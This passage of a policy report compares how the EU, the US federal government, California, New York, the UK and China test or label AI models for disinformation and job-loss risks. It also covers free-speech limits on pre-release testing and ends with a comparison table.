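The Act also requires labels on AI content after release. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally has had to label it, with lighter rules for obvious satire and art. AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks, though systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents the measures as a way to reduce deception and help people make informed choices. Labels probably help with honest users, but propagandists have good reason to remove them. As Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares, labels also do little about persuasion itself, because a chatbot can change people's minds even when they know what it is. This happened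 in the experiments on voters in the US, Canada and Poland.

### The United States: voluntary tests for national security

The US government briefly had a mandatory reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order focused mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. It dealt with disinformation separately, through research on how to label and detect AI-generated content.

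The order also asked the president's economic advisers to study AI's effects on the labour market, and the Department of Labor to examine how well the government could help displaced workers. These requests were an unusually direct attempt to prepare for job losses, but the advisers' study, published in July 2024, covered AI in general, and developers could release models without waiting for it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, which also ended the reporting rule.

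Government testing remained voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the centre has since changed its name again. The administration told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre could advise a developer to fix a problem, but the agreements gave it no power to stop a release.

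CAISI has tested for one kind of misleading content, foreign propaganda in a model's answers. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it used for comparison. It ran these tests after the models were released. Testing how much an American model could help a domestic propagandist would be quite different.

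The federal vetting for national security risks that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary, as is the testing framework that followed in August. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a test for foreign influence operations, which could count as a security risk. Unemployment is much harder to fit within the order's focus on national security.

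In September 2026 the president and leading AI companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could check whether a company tests for manipulation, but only if the standards or the company's own rules call for such a test. Companies do not have to study disinformation or jobs to meet either deadline.

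The government used export controls to order Anthropic's new models offline in June 2026 because it was concerned about cyberattacks, according to Bertuzzi. It can therefore stop a model quickly when it sees a security threat, even though it has no general system for licensing models. Export controls would be difficult to use against a model that threatened only translators' jobs, since the harm would come from lawful domestic use.

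### California, New York and the UK

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This last requirement covers some unreleased models, which the EU's rules may not.

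The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Disinformation and job loss do not qualify, however much damage they do. The state can fine a developer that breaks its published promises, but it does not approve models.

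New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The revised law, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety plans and rapid reports of incidents. Like California's, it is concerned with catastrophes and does not make developers assess disinformation or jobs. (New York's proposals on reporting AI job losses are separate and apply to employers.)

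The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. It has attracted excellent researchers even though, as the experts behind the EU's safety chapter pointed out, it has no regulation to enforce. Several of its researchers worked on the experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, making it one of the few government bodies to have studied political persuasion in depth. The institute could repeat the experiments on an unreleased model if a developer allowed it, but it could not make the developer act on the results.

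### China's test before launch

China has the clearest power to refuse release. Rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to generative AI services that the public in mainland China can use and that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before launching one, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Local officials review the application and may test the service before the national regulator decides. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

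A technical standard from 2024 explains how to test a service. The company prepares a set of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also prepares a set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The standard sets pass marks for samples from each set.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
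|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer permitted questions? | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. If the model refuses 285 of the 300 forbidden questions but also refuses 40 of the permitted ones, it passes the second test and fails the third, which allows at most 15 refusals. The company has to retrain the model or adjust its filters until the model can distinguish the two kinds of question.

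This makes the Chinese system more precise than the European one. A company in China knows how many questions to ask and what score it needs, whereas the EU leaves each developer to choose its own limit for manipulation. The Chinese system is more precise partly because it tests something simpler. A grader can compare an answer with a list of forbidden subjects in a minute, but has to run an experiment to find out whether a chatbot changes people's minds.

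The assessment also would not detect every way a model could be used for propaganda. It checks how a service offered to the public in China answers questions, and it exempts companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public. A model could pass every test and still write ten thousand posts aimed at voters in Poland. The standard also covers discrimination based on occupation, but it does not require a forecast of job losses.

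### When a test for false content becomes censorship

The Chinese rules ban "false and harmful information" as well as content that damages the country's image or undermines the political system. A chatbot tested against these rules could fail for giving an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but pass if it repeated a false official denial. The same test could reduce invented medical advice and protect the government from criticism, and users could not easily tell which purpose a particular refusal served.

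Testing before release makes this danger worse in some ways. Readers may notice when a government removes an article, and the author can object, but there is no article to miss when a company trains a model to avoid a subject before anybody uses it. One decision also affects every user and every product that other companies build on the model.

American law makes a similar system very difficult to introduce. Courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would harm national security. In 2012 the court ruled that the constitution can protect false statements, in the case of a man who had lied about winning a military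 medal. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the right to free speech.

Courts have not settled how far these protections apply to an AI model. In May 2025 a federal judge declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A law that required developers to measure and report a model's persuasiveness would probably be easier to defend than one that banned a model's release until officials approved its political answers. But even a reporting requirement can raise constitutional problems if it forces a company to adopt the government's view of a disputed subject.

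European law allows more regulation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions that are lawful, necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU's Code also gives risks to "freedom of expression and information" as an example of possible systemic risks. In principle, then, a developer should consider both whether its model helps propagandists and whether its safeguards suppress lawful debate.

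The Trump administration has taken the free-speech objection seriously in its own rules, though not consistently. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for testing whether Chinese models repeat Chinese government talking points. Such tests require officials to decide which political claims are misleading, even though the tests do not by themselves censor anyone.

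A government can avoid much of this problem by testing how a model persuades people instead of which opinions it expresses. For example, researchers could have the model argue both for and against a new tax, then measure how far people's opinions move in each direction, how many of the model's factual claims are wrong and whether it follows instructions to hide who it is working for. The government doesn't have to decide whether the tax is a good idea to run this test. The test can also check the model's accuracy on simple facts, such as the date of an election, with little political risk.

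Someone would still have to decide how persuasive a model may be. Charities and propagandists both need to persuade, so a low limit would suppress a good deal of lawful speech. Independent testers, published methods and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse of this power less likely. China's system offers weak protection against such abuse because its regulator serves the government that chatbot users might want to criticise.

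### How the systems compare

The table covers only what each system requires or is known to test. A "no" in the last two columns means the system does not require an assessment of that subject.

| System | What it examines | When | Can it stop a release? | Disinformation | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risks, which the developer assesses | Before release and regularly afterwards | The developer must hold back a model with unacceptable risks, and the Commission can restrict or recall one on the market | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Not named |
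| US federal testing, June and August 2026 | National security risks | Up to 30 days before release | No, because testing is voluntary, though export controls have removed a model | Not known, since the framework is unpublished | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' safety teams, audits and internal controls | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No | Not in the deadlines | Not in the deadlines |
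| California's law | Catastrophic risks | Report due by release | No | No | No |
| New York's law | Catastrophic risks | From January 2027 | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly security risks, with some research on persuasion | Before or after release, by agreement | No | Research only | No |
| China's security assessment | A public service's answers | Before public launch | Yes | Yes, as the government defines it | No |
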